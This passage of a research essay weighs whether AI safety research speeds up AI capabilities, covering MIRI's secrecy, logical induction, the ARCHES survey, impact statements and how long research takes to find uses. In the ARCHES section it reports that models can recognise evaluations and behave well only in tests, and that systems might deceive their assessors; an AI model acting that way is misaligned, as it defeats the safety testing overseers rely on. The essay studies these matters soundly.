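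Secrecy also had a benefit that held even when the worry about an idea turned out to be "paranoid or silly". Soares reported that many MIRI researchers, including himself, flinched away from ideas whose capability implications they hadn't thought through. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a lengthy process, researchers said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. They could have an idea first and decide later whether it was dangerous.

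The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a small group of people who knew what the closed rooms were for. But the effect is plausible, and it would mean that a feared side effect can hinder safety research before anything is published. Soares expected secrecy to make recruitment, fundraising and outside feedback harder, but still predicted that it would speed up the research significantly overall.

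### Critch's argument that secrecy was mostly unnecessary

Critch had done this kind of research himself, having co-written MIRI's best-known theoretical paper with Soares and three others. In his 2020 review of research areas, he guessed that MIRI made about half the world's progress in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason and decide. Soares had called the 2017 work "quite contiguous" with this older programme.

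Critch agreed that agent foundations could be misused. A very good theory of human decision-making might help advertisers control public opinion, for example, or help somebody build a powerful decision-making system that was bad for humanity. But he didn't think researchers had to be especially careful to keep their work secret, because fundamental theoretical results are hard to communicate at all, "let alone by accident". He advised them to steer their results towards uses such as interpretability and fairness.

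Soares's experience supports Critch, because people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why MIRI had done the work. He said MIRI's research at the time was, at best, like the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could pass on his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of notes. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations that other scientists could use.

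The comparison also shows that Critch's argument works well for rough notes and accidental leaks, but much less well for a finished theory that MIRI has worked hard to explain. Soares thought that ideas spread quickly once somebody has distilled them. MIRI's plan depended on reaching that stage, because a theory that nobody else could follow would be safe from misuse, but AI developers couldn't use it to make their systems safer either.

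It may not cover software, either. Critch was writing about theoretical results, but the 2017 project also produced programs, which people can run without understanding the theory behind them.

### The project's failure

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the team had implemented its ideas badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, some moved to other projects, and some tried to rescue the work.

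MIRI gave up on the research partly because progress was slow, which is some evidence against the prediction that secrecy would speed up the work. The work might have gone even more slowly in public, so this doesn't refute the prediction. But outside researchers might also have spotted a flaw in the theory sooner, and Soares had listed the loss of such feedback as a drawback of secrecy.

The research's failure provides very little evidence about whether the fear of side effects was justified, because Soares had warned about what might happen if the research succeeded.

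The project may still have produced something useful even though it failed at its main aim. A team that fails to replace gradient descent can still come up with a good algorithm or a helpful way of testing one. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, and within about a year other researchers were reporting gains from related methods. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's project left behind anything like that, because most of the work was still unpublished at the end of 2020 and MIRI cautioned that its public research was unrepresentative of the rest. MIRI has since prioritized policy and public communication, so a full release looks unlikely.

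### Logical induction after ten years

Some of MIRI's earlier theory is public, so readers can check what became of it. The best comparison is the paper "Logical Induction", which Critch and Soares helped write.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, including distant digits of π. Logical induction treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price as the reasoner's probability. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Suppose shares in "the *n*th digit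 of π is a 7" keep selling for 15 cents as *n* grows. A trader who sells a share for each *n* will have to pay out on about one in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents a share. To stop this, the price has to settle near 10 cents, which is the sensible probability for someone who can't calculate the digits. The algorithm prevents such profits by combining a growing number of traders into one firm each day, then finding prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

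Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the 2018 post that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though the work involved no practical engineering. Publishing it therefore amounted to a forecast that it was safe to release, though Salamon didn't describe the check or say what period the forecast covered.

A reader in 2016 had good reason to agree. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also proved that no program can work out, for every provable statement, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch had worked on for two years, still found no useful estimates of how much computation such a reasoner would need.

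Automated theorem proving is the obvious place to look for a capability use of logical induction, because a program has to guess which statements are worth trying to prove. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) discusses logical induction and shares its aim of reasoning without knowing every consequence in advance, but takes what it calls the opposite approach. The reasoning models that DeepSeek described learned from checked answers and graded proofs, without the market of traders used in logical induction.

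Most of the other follow-up work is theory. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) develops an account of rational decisions for agents that can't work out every logical fact. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) proposes a rival framework, partly because logical induction is hard to extend beyond formal logic. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still presents logical induction to mathematicians as one way to handle uncertainty about unproved statements.

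The closest thing to a capability use appeared that same month, ten years after the original paper. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) trained language models using an idea borrowed from that paper, traders with limited abilities. If a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation, a trader can sell a share in each for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out only $1. The training penalises the model for the profit such a trader could make. It also needs a penalty for probabilities that don't match known facts, because otherwise a model can become perfectly consistent by answering 50% to everything. With both penalties, a 1.5-billion-parameter model contradicted itself far less on negated claims than one trained only on facts. Its accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the other model, a difference smaller than the typical variation between training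 runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four collapsed to about 51% accuracy.

That is a gain in consistency with little or no gain in accuracy, and logical induction deserves only part of the credit. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s had used guaranteed betting losses to argue for the laws of probability, and both Garrabrant and Dragonevskiy build on that tradition. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar trading method to correct a language model's predictions about world events. It did not cite logical induction, so researchers could evidently arrive at this method without MIRI. The corrected forecaster was more consistent on the checks it was optimised for but not reliably more accurate.

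MIRI's judgment that logical induction was safe to publish has held up for ten years. That is some evidence against the fear that any insight into reasoning will eventually advance AI capabilities, but it comes from a single paper that contained no engineering and that MIRI released only after checking it for danger. The papers and programs that MIRI held back could easily have been riskier.

Another MIRI result from the same period looks less settled. When two agents try to predict each other, each has to predict the other's prediction of its own prediction, and so on forever. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that can give consistent answers about programs despite this circularity, even when those programs can consult the device themselves. MIRI researchers published the construction in 2015. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025)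 used it in a theory of how AI agents could learn to predict and cooperate with one another. Most of the team worked at Google, and they hoped the theory would help train agents with better social abilities.

So far this is mathematics about idealised agents, so it belongs under "not yet". But it is close to what Soares had in mind, because a team at a large AI company found a decade-old piece of abstract safety theory useful for a problem of its own. A five-year forecast made in 2015 would have expired long before then.

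### Why a side effect may fail to arrive

MIRI's work illustrates several reasons why a feared effect may be absent, and they have different implications for the forecast.

| Why nothing arrived | Where it may apply | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People could use the result, but it didn't help capabilities | Logical induction, so far | Supports an all-clear for that result |
| Few people understood the result | Logical induction, possibly | Supports Critch for now, but a better explanation could change this |
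| The research failed | The main aim of the 2017 project | Leaves a warning about success untested |
| The result stayed secret | By-products of the 2017 project, if there were any | Leaves the warning untested, and the secrecy may have worked |

Even when a result is public, it can be hard to tell whether it had no effect on capabilities because it was harmless or because few people read or understood it. *Logical Induction* runs to well over a hundred pages, and machine learning researchers had little reason to read it. But MIRI also published an abridged version, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central definition in a few lines. The algorithm's impracticality is probably the better explanation, since it was too slow to be useful even to engineers who understood it perfectly.

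The 2017 project both failed and stayed secret, and either could explain why the feared side effect never appeared. Publishing everything now would only partly settle which one does. If developers found something useful in the old code, that would show the fear was reasonable. If they didn't, the work might have been harmless, or it might have contained an idea that would have helped them in 2018 but that someone else has since discovered.

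## Forecasts written down in advance: the 2020 survey of research directions and risk statements in papers

MIRI dealt with side effects it couldn't predict by publishing very little. Other researchers kept publishing but also wrote down what might go wrong. Their warnings are dated, so readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of what was predicted, but many are hard to score as right or wrong.

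### Side effects of 29 research directions

In 2020 Critch and David Krueger, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The survey covers 29 research directions that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction and discusses possible side effects of each. Critch and Krueger included directions that could do harm, because restricting the survey to harmless ones would have left "a very empty document".

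The 2020 survey also stresses that it describes what might happen, not what will, so it's slightly unfair to score these passages as forecasts. But a team deciding whether to publish has to use statements about what might happen, and scoring the passages shows how much they would have helped. Several refer to "prepotent" AI, which roughly means AI that people couldn't stop and that would change the world at least as much as humanity has.

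| Research direction | Possible side effect described in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Engineers can build much more complex systems, but the tools fail on nearly prepotent ones | Not borne out so far |
| Calibrated confidence | Technology speeds up, but the methods fail on nearly prepotent systems | Too vague to check |
| Theory of bounded rationality (reasoning with limited computing power) | Researchers can skip experiments whose results the theory predicts | Open, since nobody has such a theory |
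| Inferring what people believe | AI absorbs human knowledge from text on a huge scale | Happened by another route |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Few, apart from false confidence | All-clear holds so far |
| Hierarchies of AI systems with human overseers | General capabilities improve, perhaps without the oversight | Happened, mostly for other reasons |
| Making an AI unsure which copy of itself it is | The AI recognises tests and behaves differently in them | Happened by another route |

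Three of the seven predicted effects occurred, but the research direction named in the warning probably did little to cause any of them.

In their passage on inferring beliefs, Critch and Krueger wrote that if an AI system could read and understand text, all the knowledge on the internet might become available to it in a usable form, which would remove one of the main barriers to prepotence. OpenAI published GPT-3 at almost the same time, and its successors have gone a long way towards making that knowledge usable. They were trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, without any special method for working out what people believe, so a researcher who gave up work on belief inference in 2020 would not have prevented this outcome.

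Hierarchies of AI systems are a similar case. The survey called them "a clear avenue for general AI capabilities advancements", unusually definite wording for these passages. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents, with one directing the others, had beaten a single agent by about 90% on the company's own research test. But companies had obvious reasons to try this anyway. The survey described hierarchical planning as neither new nor neglected, and cited work on it from 1993.

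The last row refers to Critch and Krueger's suggestion that an AI might accept shutdown more readily if it suspected it was still in a test, since disobeying could mean its developers never deployed it. But an AI that thinks about this may work out when it really is in a test, and behave well only then. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use at rates well above chance. Developers hadn't needed to build in this ability deliberately. It is a problem for safety testing, but somewhat different from a gain in general capability.

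The survey described engineers using transparency tools to manage systems that would otherwise be too complicated to build. Developers instead built vastly larger models without understanding them. Interpretability did influence some new architectures, through the induction head test, but the passage would not have led a reader to look for that. The warning about calibrated confidence is harder to assess because it doesn't indicate how much the work might speed up technology. It does suggest one specific difficulty, that it might be harder to get a reliable safety report from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors.

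The mechanism in the warning about bounded rationality is at least plausible. Developers already skip some experiments by using scaling laws, equations fitted to small training runs to estimate the results of larger ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error on next-word prediction from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But scaling laws came from measuring trained networks, and logical induction, the closest thing in the survey to the proposed theory, has not been used to skip experiments.

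Critch and Krueger came close to saying that corrigibility research had no harmful side effects, and no general capability gain from it has become apparent since. However, they had listed some drawbacks of all methods for getting one AI system to serve one person, which a careful reader would have to apply to corrigibility too. For instance, developers who think they can control a system may be more willing to race ahead and deploy it.

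The 2020 survey warned that if safety researchers publish every test they have, developers can fix exactly the faults those tests detect and miss the others. It recommended keeping some tests back for high-stakes systems. This advice is easier to act on than most of the survey's other warnings because it doesn't depend on predicting what anyone will invent.

### Which fields would become crowded

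Later in 2020, Critch scored ten research areas for how neglected they had been in 2015, how neglected they were at the time of scoring, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. A score of 10 means very neglected.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
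| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects of an AI's actions | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

These forecasts are relevant to side effects in two ways, although they don't predict them directly. First, if an area is about to become crowded, somebody else will probably publish a similar result soon, so a single paper has a smaller counterfactual effect. Second, commercial demand is one reason areas become crowded. Critch expected robustness to attract plenty of work because companies need it to release products, and that need is also a reason to expect capability side effects from robustness research.

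*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides an early check, although its purpose was to examine how far AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. The study used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the safety papers in 2020 to 0.6%, but the number of agent foundations papers barely changed, going from six of 34 to about eight of 1,282. The 2020 share is also uncertain, since one more or one fewer paper would have moved it by about three percentage points, and Silva marks it as unstable.

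Critch had said that academic work on agent foundations hadn't grown much and that he didn't expect it to. He gave it the highest neglect score of the ten areas for 2030. So far he has been right, although he expected it to become slightly less neglected, and its share of all accepted papers roughly halved. (The count leaves out work that never reaches these conferences, including much of MIRI's.)

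He also did well on interpretability, for which he predicted one of the two largest falls in neglect. The number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to about 417, or from 0.3% to 2% of everything the conferences accepted, even though their share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Fairness, which he expected to change little, went from very roughly 1.8% to 2.4% of accepted papers.

Other rows are harder to check. Silva found only 19 papers on multi-agent safety published in six years, but most multi-agent reinforcement learning has nothing to do with safety, so the study would have classified it as general machine learning. Critch called his scores entirely subjective and didn't say what would count as a 4 or a 7, so his ranking of the areas is easier to judge than the scores themselves. It is also too early to check his scores for 2030.

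Still, these forecasts look better than most of the warnings about side effects. This may be because attention to a field usually changes gradually and can be measured, while a side effect can depend on a single unusual reader finding an unexpected use.

### Questions for authors about their own papers

Authors know their work better than a surveyor covering 29 fields does, so they might foresee more. The x-risk sheet that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed asks them to try. Six of its fifteen questions concern capabilities:

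| Question | What the author has to consider |
|---|---|
| 9 | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? |
| 10 | How might it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks? |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness? |
| 13 | Among people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the ability in question? |
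| 14 | Does it improve safety by way of better capabilities? |

Authors answer the first two questions in writing and the rest by ticking a box. A tick is meant as a warning sign, but Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive.

They filled in several sheets as examples. One concerns Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet lists this as a small contribution to general capabilities, because other tools already gave similar speedups. This kind of side effect is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with the idea in the paper.

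Another example is the sheet for a 2018 anomaly detection method. It names a specific route to a side effect: anomaly detection might improve active learning, in which a model picks the examples it most needs labels for. It then gives reasons to expect little from this, including that the two fields had so far barely influenced each other. The answer is good, but it was written more than three years after the method came out, when some of the outcome was already known.

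The questions also work on recent papers. Models often refuse a harmful request that someone makes plainly but comply when the same request comes in disguise. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, pair each open-ended prompt with a version that a program can check, such as a multiple-choice question. Their training adds a penalty for the gap between the two:

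$$\left(R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{checked}}\right)^2$$

$R$ measures how badly the model does on each version. The method treats $R_{\text{checked}}$ as fixed when it applies the penalty, because otherwise training could close the gap by making the model worse at the checked version.

Wang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics as well as on safety and moral reasoning, so an author filling in the sheet would have good reason to tick questions 11 and 12. Reasoning models improved fastest on tasks where programs could check their answers, and developers would like to extend that progress to other tasks. A method for carrying good behaviour from checked to unchecked prompts might help them do that, which would be a less obvious side effect. This is a guess, but it is specific enough that in a few years somebody could look for companies that had used the method this way.

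In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) train small add-on components only on harmful answers, rather than training a model to refuse. They then use safe answers, only 800 in their main experiments, to train a router that combines these components into replies that are safe but still informative. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, the share of safe replies rose from 17.4% to 90.8%, and the average informativeness score rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10.

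Question 12 lists informativeness among the general goals, so part of the intended benefit counts as a possible capability gain. Somebody could also misuse the model by running the harmful components without the router. The added danger may be small, given how rarely the original model replied safely. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with bad aims. Question 10 is broad enough to cover this risk, though an author who thought only about benchmark scores would miss it.

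The sheet's main weakness as a forecasting tool is that it has no questions about an effect's likelihood, size or timing. "A way in which this hastens general capabilities" can be a one-in-two possibility or a one-in-a-thousand one, so nobody can say years later that the author's answer was wrong.

### The sheet for representation engineering

A sheet that authors attached to their own new paper is a better test. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) includes one, and its team included both Hendrycks and Mazeika, so the team understood the questions as well as anyone could.

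Representation engineering looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. The researchers give the model similar tasks under two instructions, for example to be honest and to be dishonest, and record the activity each time. They then find the direction $v$ along which the two sets of recordings differ most consistently. To monitor the model, they measure how far its activity $h$ points along $v$. To steer it, they can push the activity in that direction while the model is writing:

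$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a stronger push, and a negative one pushes the other way. Nobody has to retrain the model.

Zou and colleagues wrote in answer to question 9 that the method mainly improves transparency and control. Because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour, they wrote, "it is not improving general capabilities in any broad way". The only danger they named for question 10 was that people might worry less about deceptive AI, which might lead developers or countries to race harder. They left questions 13 and 14 blank.

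Other researchers have since used steering to improve reasoning. In 2025 Bertram Højer, Oliver Jarvis and Stefan Heinrich used representation engineering to improve small language models' results on logical and mathematical reasoning tasks, with no extra training. Later that year Constantin Venhoff and colleagues steered ordinary language models to reason more like models trained for it. Steering only 12% of the tokens closed up to 91% of the gap between an ordinary model and a reasoning model on two sets of maths problems.

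The forecast therefore missed a route to capability gains, but it may still have been right about their size. Venhoff's team wanted to find out what reasoning training adds to a model, and they needed existing reasoning models to learn from. There is no public sign that a leading developer relies on steering to make its models reason well. The qualification "in any broad way" was sensible, and the forecast's accuracy depends heavily on it.

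The argument for the forecast is weaker than the forecast itself. A method that leaves a model's underlying ability unchanged can still matter a great deal if it helps the model use more of that ability. InstructGPT had shown this the year before. Zou and colleagues had some evidence of it themselves, because their best method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. They interpreted this as making the model more honest about what it already represented internally, but the gain would be just as useful to someone who only wanted correct answers.

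The warning about racing is too vague to check. Developers have raced since 2023, but it would be very hard to show that any of them did so because this paper reassured them.

### Statements that conferences required

Few authors fill in an x-risk sheet, but for one year a leading machine learning conference required almost all authors to write something similar. The idea dates from 2018, when the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the main professional society for computer scientists, proposed that peer reviewers insist on it. The group compared computing papers to medical papers that describe a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects.

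In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to add a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad. It accepted 1,898 papers that year, according to Silva's count, so there should be well over a thousand dated statements to check. The organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of these statements and found that authors differed considerably in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Some described particular consequences for particular groups, while others discussed effects that almost any machine learning paper could have. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues later collected the statements from the whole conference and studied, among other things, how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits.

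Both projects analysed what authors wrote, but no study seems to have checked which predictions came true, even though the statements are already collected. A researcher could draw a few hundred at random, including some from little-known papers, and have judges look for each predicted effect. That would avoid the bias of starting with famous cases and give a rough idea of the base rate.

Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise text. In their 2020 paper's risk statement, they wrote that their techniques were generic and could apply to any task where people can judge the quality of the output, so the implications were broad. The release of ChatGPT two years later showed they were right, although they had not predicted when the effects would come or how large they would be.

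Such statements can also become a formality. ICML, another leading conference, has asked for impact statements since 2024, but its instructions offered authors a ready-made sentence to use in ordinary cases instead of making a forecast. The sentence says that the work may have many consequences for society and that none needs particular mention.

### Measuring instead of forecasting

The capability tests in *Safetywashing* avoid these problems because they replace the author's opinion with a number. That number is the correlation between models' ranking on a safety test and their ranking by general capability. For $n$ models without ties, the usual formula is

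$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models come out in the same order on both tests, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, and the safety test is mostly repeating what the capability test had already shown. A completely reversed order gives −1.

This would have been a useful check on the sheet for representation engineering. Ren and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, found that TruthfulQA scores correlated closely with general capability. An author who knew that would be less likely to treat a large gain on TruthfulQA as purely a safety gain.

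But the scores all come from existing models, so they miss side effects that appear only in models not yet built. The measurement also depends on choosing the right tests. The gain from process supervision would have shown up at once, because that research was already measuring mathematical reasoning. InstructGPT could have looked like a loss or a gain, depending on the tests. The paper on induction heads explained how existing models work, so there was no new model to score.

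## How long research takes to find its uses

Anyone who checked the 2020 NeurIPS statements today would have to decide how to count predicted effects that haven't appeared after six years. Calling them false alarms makes sense if research usually finds its uses within two or three years, but not if it usually takes twenty. In the 1960s, two US government agencies paid for large studies of where new technology comes from, and the results were very different.

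### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its spending on research had paid off. Its staff picked 20 recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. For each system, a team of specialists looked for science and technology that the system's predecessor hadn't used, then traced each piece back to the people who first tried the idea. They called each new idea, together with the work to test it, an "event". The teams had about three months per system and counted only work done after the Second World War. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 events.

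Hardly any of these events were undirected science, meaning research done without a particular use in mind. In a 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science made up 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique. The history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70%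 of the key events in these histories were undirected research, which was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for by | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | 20 military systems | Five innovations, mostly civilian |
| How far back | About 20 years | More than a century |
| What counted | Advances the predecessor lacked | Key events leading to the innovation |
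| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

Each agency concluded that the kind of research it funded was the kind that mattered, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of both conclusions.

### How much the look-back explains

*Federal Research Impact Assessment* (Kostoff, 1995), a review of ways to evaluate research, argued that Hindsight missed much of the undirected research because it looked back only twenty years. Undirected research is most frequent about thirty years before an innovation, compared with about ten years for research aimed at a particular use. Some innovations can be traced to research done eighty or ninety years earlier.

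The dates in TRACES allow a rough test of this explanation. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the undirected events had already happened, compared with 38% of the events aimed at a use. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 undirected and 30 aimed at a use. Counting only the last twenty years would keep 21 undirected events and about 19 aimed at a use, so the undirected share would fall from 70% to 53%, which is still far above 0.3%.

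Hindsight had a second, stricter limit. The teams compared each system with one designed 10 to 20 years earlier and counted only the differences. Newton's laws, for example, got no credit because both the old and new missiles relied on them. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that they hadn't analysed the knowledge the old and new systems shared, and they didn't question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more. They thought such science mostly reached engineers in condensed form, through established theories, handbooks and university courses.

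Hindsight's method subtracts older knowledge, so we would expect its events to become rarer well before the twenty-year limit, as they did. This decline therefore doesn't show that going back further would have added few events. The look-back, in both forms, probably explains most of the disagreement. The rest may come from the choice of cases, since the first video recorder presumably needs more new science than the next model of a missile, and from the TRACES teams' freedom in classifying events.

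The same ambiguity affects capability side effects. Qwen3-Next, a hybrid language model from Alibaba, uses Gated DeltaNet layers. The Gated DeltaNet paper came out nine months before the model, but the layer's central idea comes from a 1960 learning rule, so the lag is either nine months or 65 years, depending on which work gets the credit. People who worry about side effects usually ask what distinguishes a new model from older ones, so they tend to find short lags and overlook old papers.

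### Lags among the successes

Hindsight's figures are more useful for a team with an applied result. Basic research directed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. Even highly applied work often took five to ten years, because engineers had to combine it with many other advances.

Some research found a use almost immediately. Of the events behind the Lance missile, 41% happened after development of the missile had started, and for Minuteman II it was 60%. Engineers needed new research because existing technology hadn't solved problems they had expected it to solve. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that the transfer of ideas depended heavily on personal contact between researchers and the engineers who needed their results. If that carries over to AI, a safety team at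 a company that trains large models should expect shorter lags than a team like MIRI's, which had few such engineers nearby even before it stopped publishing.

These figures describe only research that somebody eventually used. *Quantitative Methods of Research Evaluation Used by the U.S. Federal Government* (Hicks, Kroll and colleagues, 2002) explains that tracing innovations back to earlier research starts from a small, non-random set of innovations and leaves out research that led nowhere. Evaluators could instead start with a batch of papers and follow them forward. Kostoff says people rarely do this because hardly anyone keeps the data and sponsors have little interest in examining research that may have gone nowhere. Backward tracing can therefore suggest how long a side effect takes to appear if it does, but not how many papers have one.

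### Following millions of papers forward

Citation databases make it possible to follow papers forward cheaply, if you're willing to treat a citation as a sign of use. In 2015 Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues looked for delayed recognition in about 22 million papers. They plotted each paper's citations per year, drew a straight line from the year of publication to the paper's best year, and measured how far the citations fell below the line:

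$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$, $\ell_t$ is the height of the line that year, and $t_m$ is the year with the most citations. A paper whose citations climb steadily scores 0. If a paper gets no citations until its tenth year and then gets 20, the line rises by 2 a year and the score is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90.

Ke and colleagues scored papers on how delayed their recognition was. The scores ran continuously from ordinary papers to extreme cases, so there is no age at which a paper is clearly too old to gain recognition. The attention often came from a different field, which makes it harder to predict because forecasters mostly know their own field.

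In one extreme case, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data drew most of its citations about a century later. It introduced the method now called principal component analysis, the standard way to find the single direction along which test scores vary most. Ren and colleagues used it this way with their chat models. But statisticians had been using the method for decades without citing Pearson, so the delay in citations greatly overstates how long the method took to find uses.

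Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones came closer to measuring use in 2017, when they linked 32 million research articles to 4.8 million US patents. An article that a patent cites is at distance 1, an article that a distance-1 article cites is at distance 2, and so on. Among articles with at least one citation, 80% led to a patent through some chain of citations, and 61% of patents led back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps. Mathematics was the furthest from patents, while parts of computer science were among the closest.

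If any chain of citations counts as a use, most cited papers have one, and predicting that a paper will have a capability side effect is safe but uninformative. A paper four citations away from an invention has probably contributed very little to it, much as induction heads contributed little to Gated DeltaNet. Counting only larger or more direct effects lowers the base rate and may well lengthen the lag. Patents are also a poor record of AI inventions, since companies can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

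### Machine learning

There don't seem to be good measurements of how long safety papers take to affect capabilities. The documented cases range from nine months, between the induction heads paper and H3, to more than five years, between the 2017 RLHF paper and ChatGPT. Steering a model's internal activity began as a safety method and was used to improve reasoning about two years later. A reasonable guess from these cases is a median of two to four years, but it is biased downwards because modern safety research is young, and a paper from 2022 can't yet have shown a lag of ten years.

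Citation ages provide some indirect evidence on machine learning as a whole. Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues compared 20 fields using about 240 million papers published between 1980 and 2023. The average age of cited work had fallen from its earlier peak by 12.8% in natural language processing and by 5.5% in machine learning. Researchers may now use new ideas sooner, or they may have stopped reading old papers, in which case those papers may contain useful ideas that have yet to be rediscovered.

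### What five silent years show

Suppose that 20% of papers of some kind eventually have a capability side effect, with a median lag of four years. Suppose also that an effect that hasn't appeared yet has the same chance of appearing each year. That chance is then about 16%, and half of the effects are still to come after four years and a quarter after eight.

Now take 1,000 such papers and wait five years.

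1. At the start, 200 papers will have a side effect at some point and 800 never will.
2. After five years the fraction of effects still to come is $2^{-5/4} = 0.42$, so 84 of the 200 haven't surfaced and 116 have.
3. The silent papers are those 84 plus the 800, which makes 884.
4. The chance that a silent paper still has an effect to come is 84/884, or 9.5%.

In general, if a share $p$ of papers have a side effect and the median lag is $m$ years, the chance after $t$ silent years is

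$$\frac{p \cdot 2^{-t/m}}{(1-p) + p \cdot 2^{-t/m}}$$

Five years of silence roughly halves the original 20%. That is worth something, but a team that had considered 20% too risky might not be happy with 9.5% either. The answer also depends a lot on the median lag:

| Median lag | Effects that surface within 5 years | Chance of one to come after 5 silent years | After 10 silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
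| 2 years | 82% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 years | 58% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 8 years | 35% | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | 16% | 17.4% | 15.0% |

If the median lag is 20 years, which is plausible for abstract theory, five years without a use is almost no evidence that the research will never find one. For the probability of an eventual use to fall from 20% to 5%, the wait must be about two and a quarter times the median lag, or nine years if the median is four and 45 years if it is 20.

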